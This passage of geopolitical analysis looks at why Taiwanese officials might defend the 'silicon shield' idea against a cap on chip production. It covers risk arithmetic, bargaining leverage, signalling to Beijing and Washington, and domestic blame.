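Suppose a minister thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the shield works. If it does, it cuts the yearly risk of war from 1 percent to 0.5. Giving it up entirely would then add 0.1 percentage points to the expected risk each year, or about 1 percent over a decade. Those odds would not frighten an investor, but the loss here would be the country. A minister could doubt the shield and still think it reckless to give it up for nothing. (A fair cap would remove only part of it, so the added risk would be smaller than this.)

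Taipei would also have a bargaining reason to defend the idea of a silicon shield. By insisting that its chips keep the island safe, it could ask for weapons and a promise of protection in return for accepting a cap. If it conceded that the chips had never deterred an attack, other governments would owe it only compensation for lost sales. Officials would therefore be wise to make the claim whether or not they believe it.

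Taiwan's leaders also have to consider how Beijing and Washington would react to what they say. Deterrence depends on what Beijing expects, and a Taiwanese president who called the shield a myth would be telling Xi that an invasion would do him less harm than he thought. He would also be telling Washington that it could move the factories to Arizona without making Taiwan any less safe. Keeping quiet about the shield, as President Lai mostly does, avoids both problems without committing him to a position.

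Domestic politics also gives Taipei a reason to reject a cap. A leader who accepted one would get the blame for a later Chinese attack, even if the cap had nothing to do with it. If he refused and peace lasted another ten years, he could credit the chips, and no one could prove him wrong. So if Taipei rejects a cap and cites the silicon shield, that will be poor evidence that its ministers believe in the shield.
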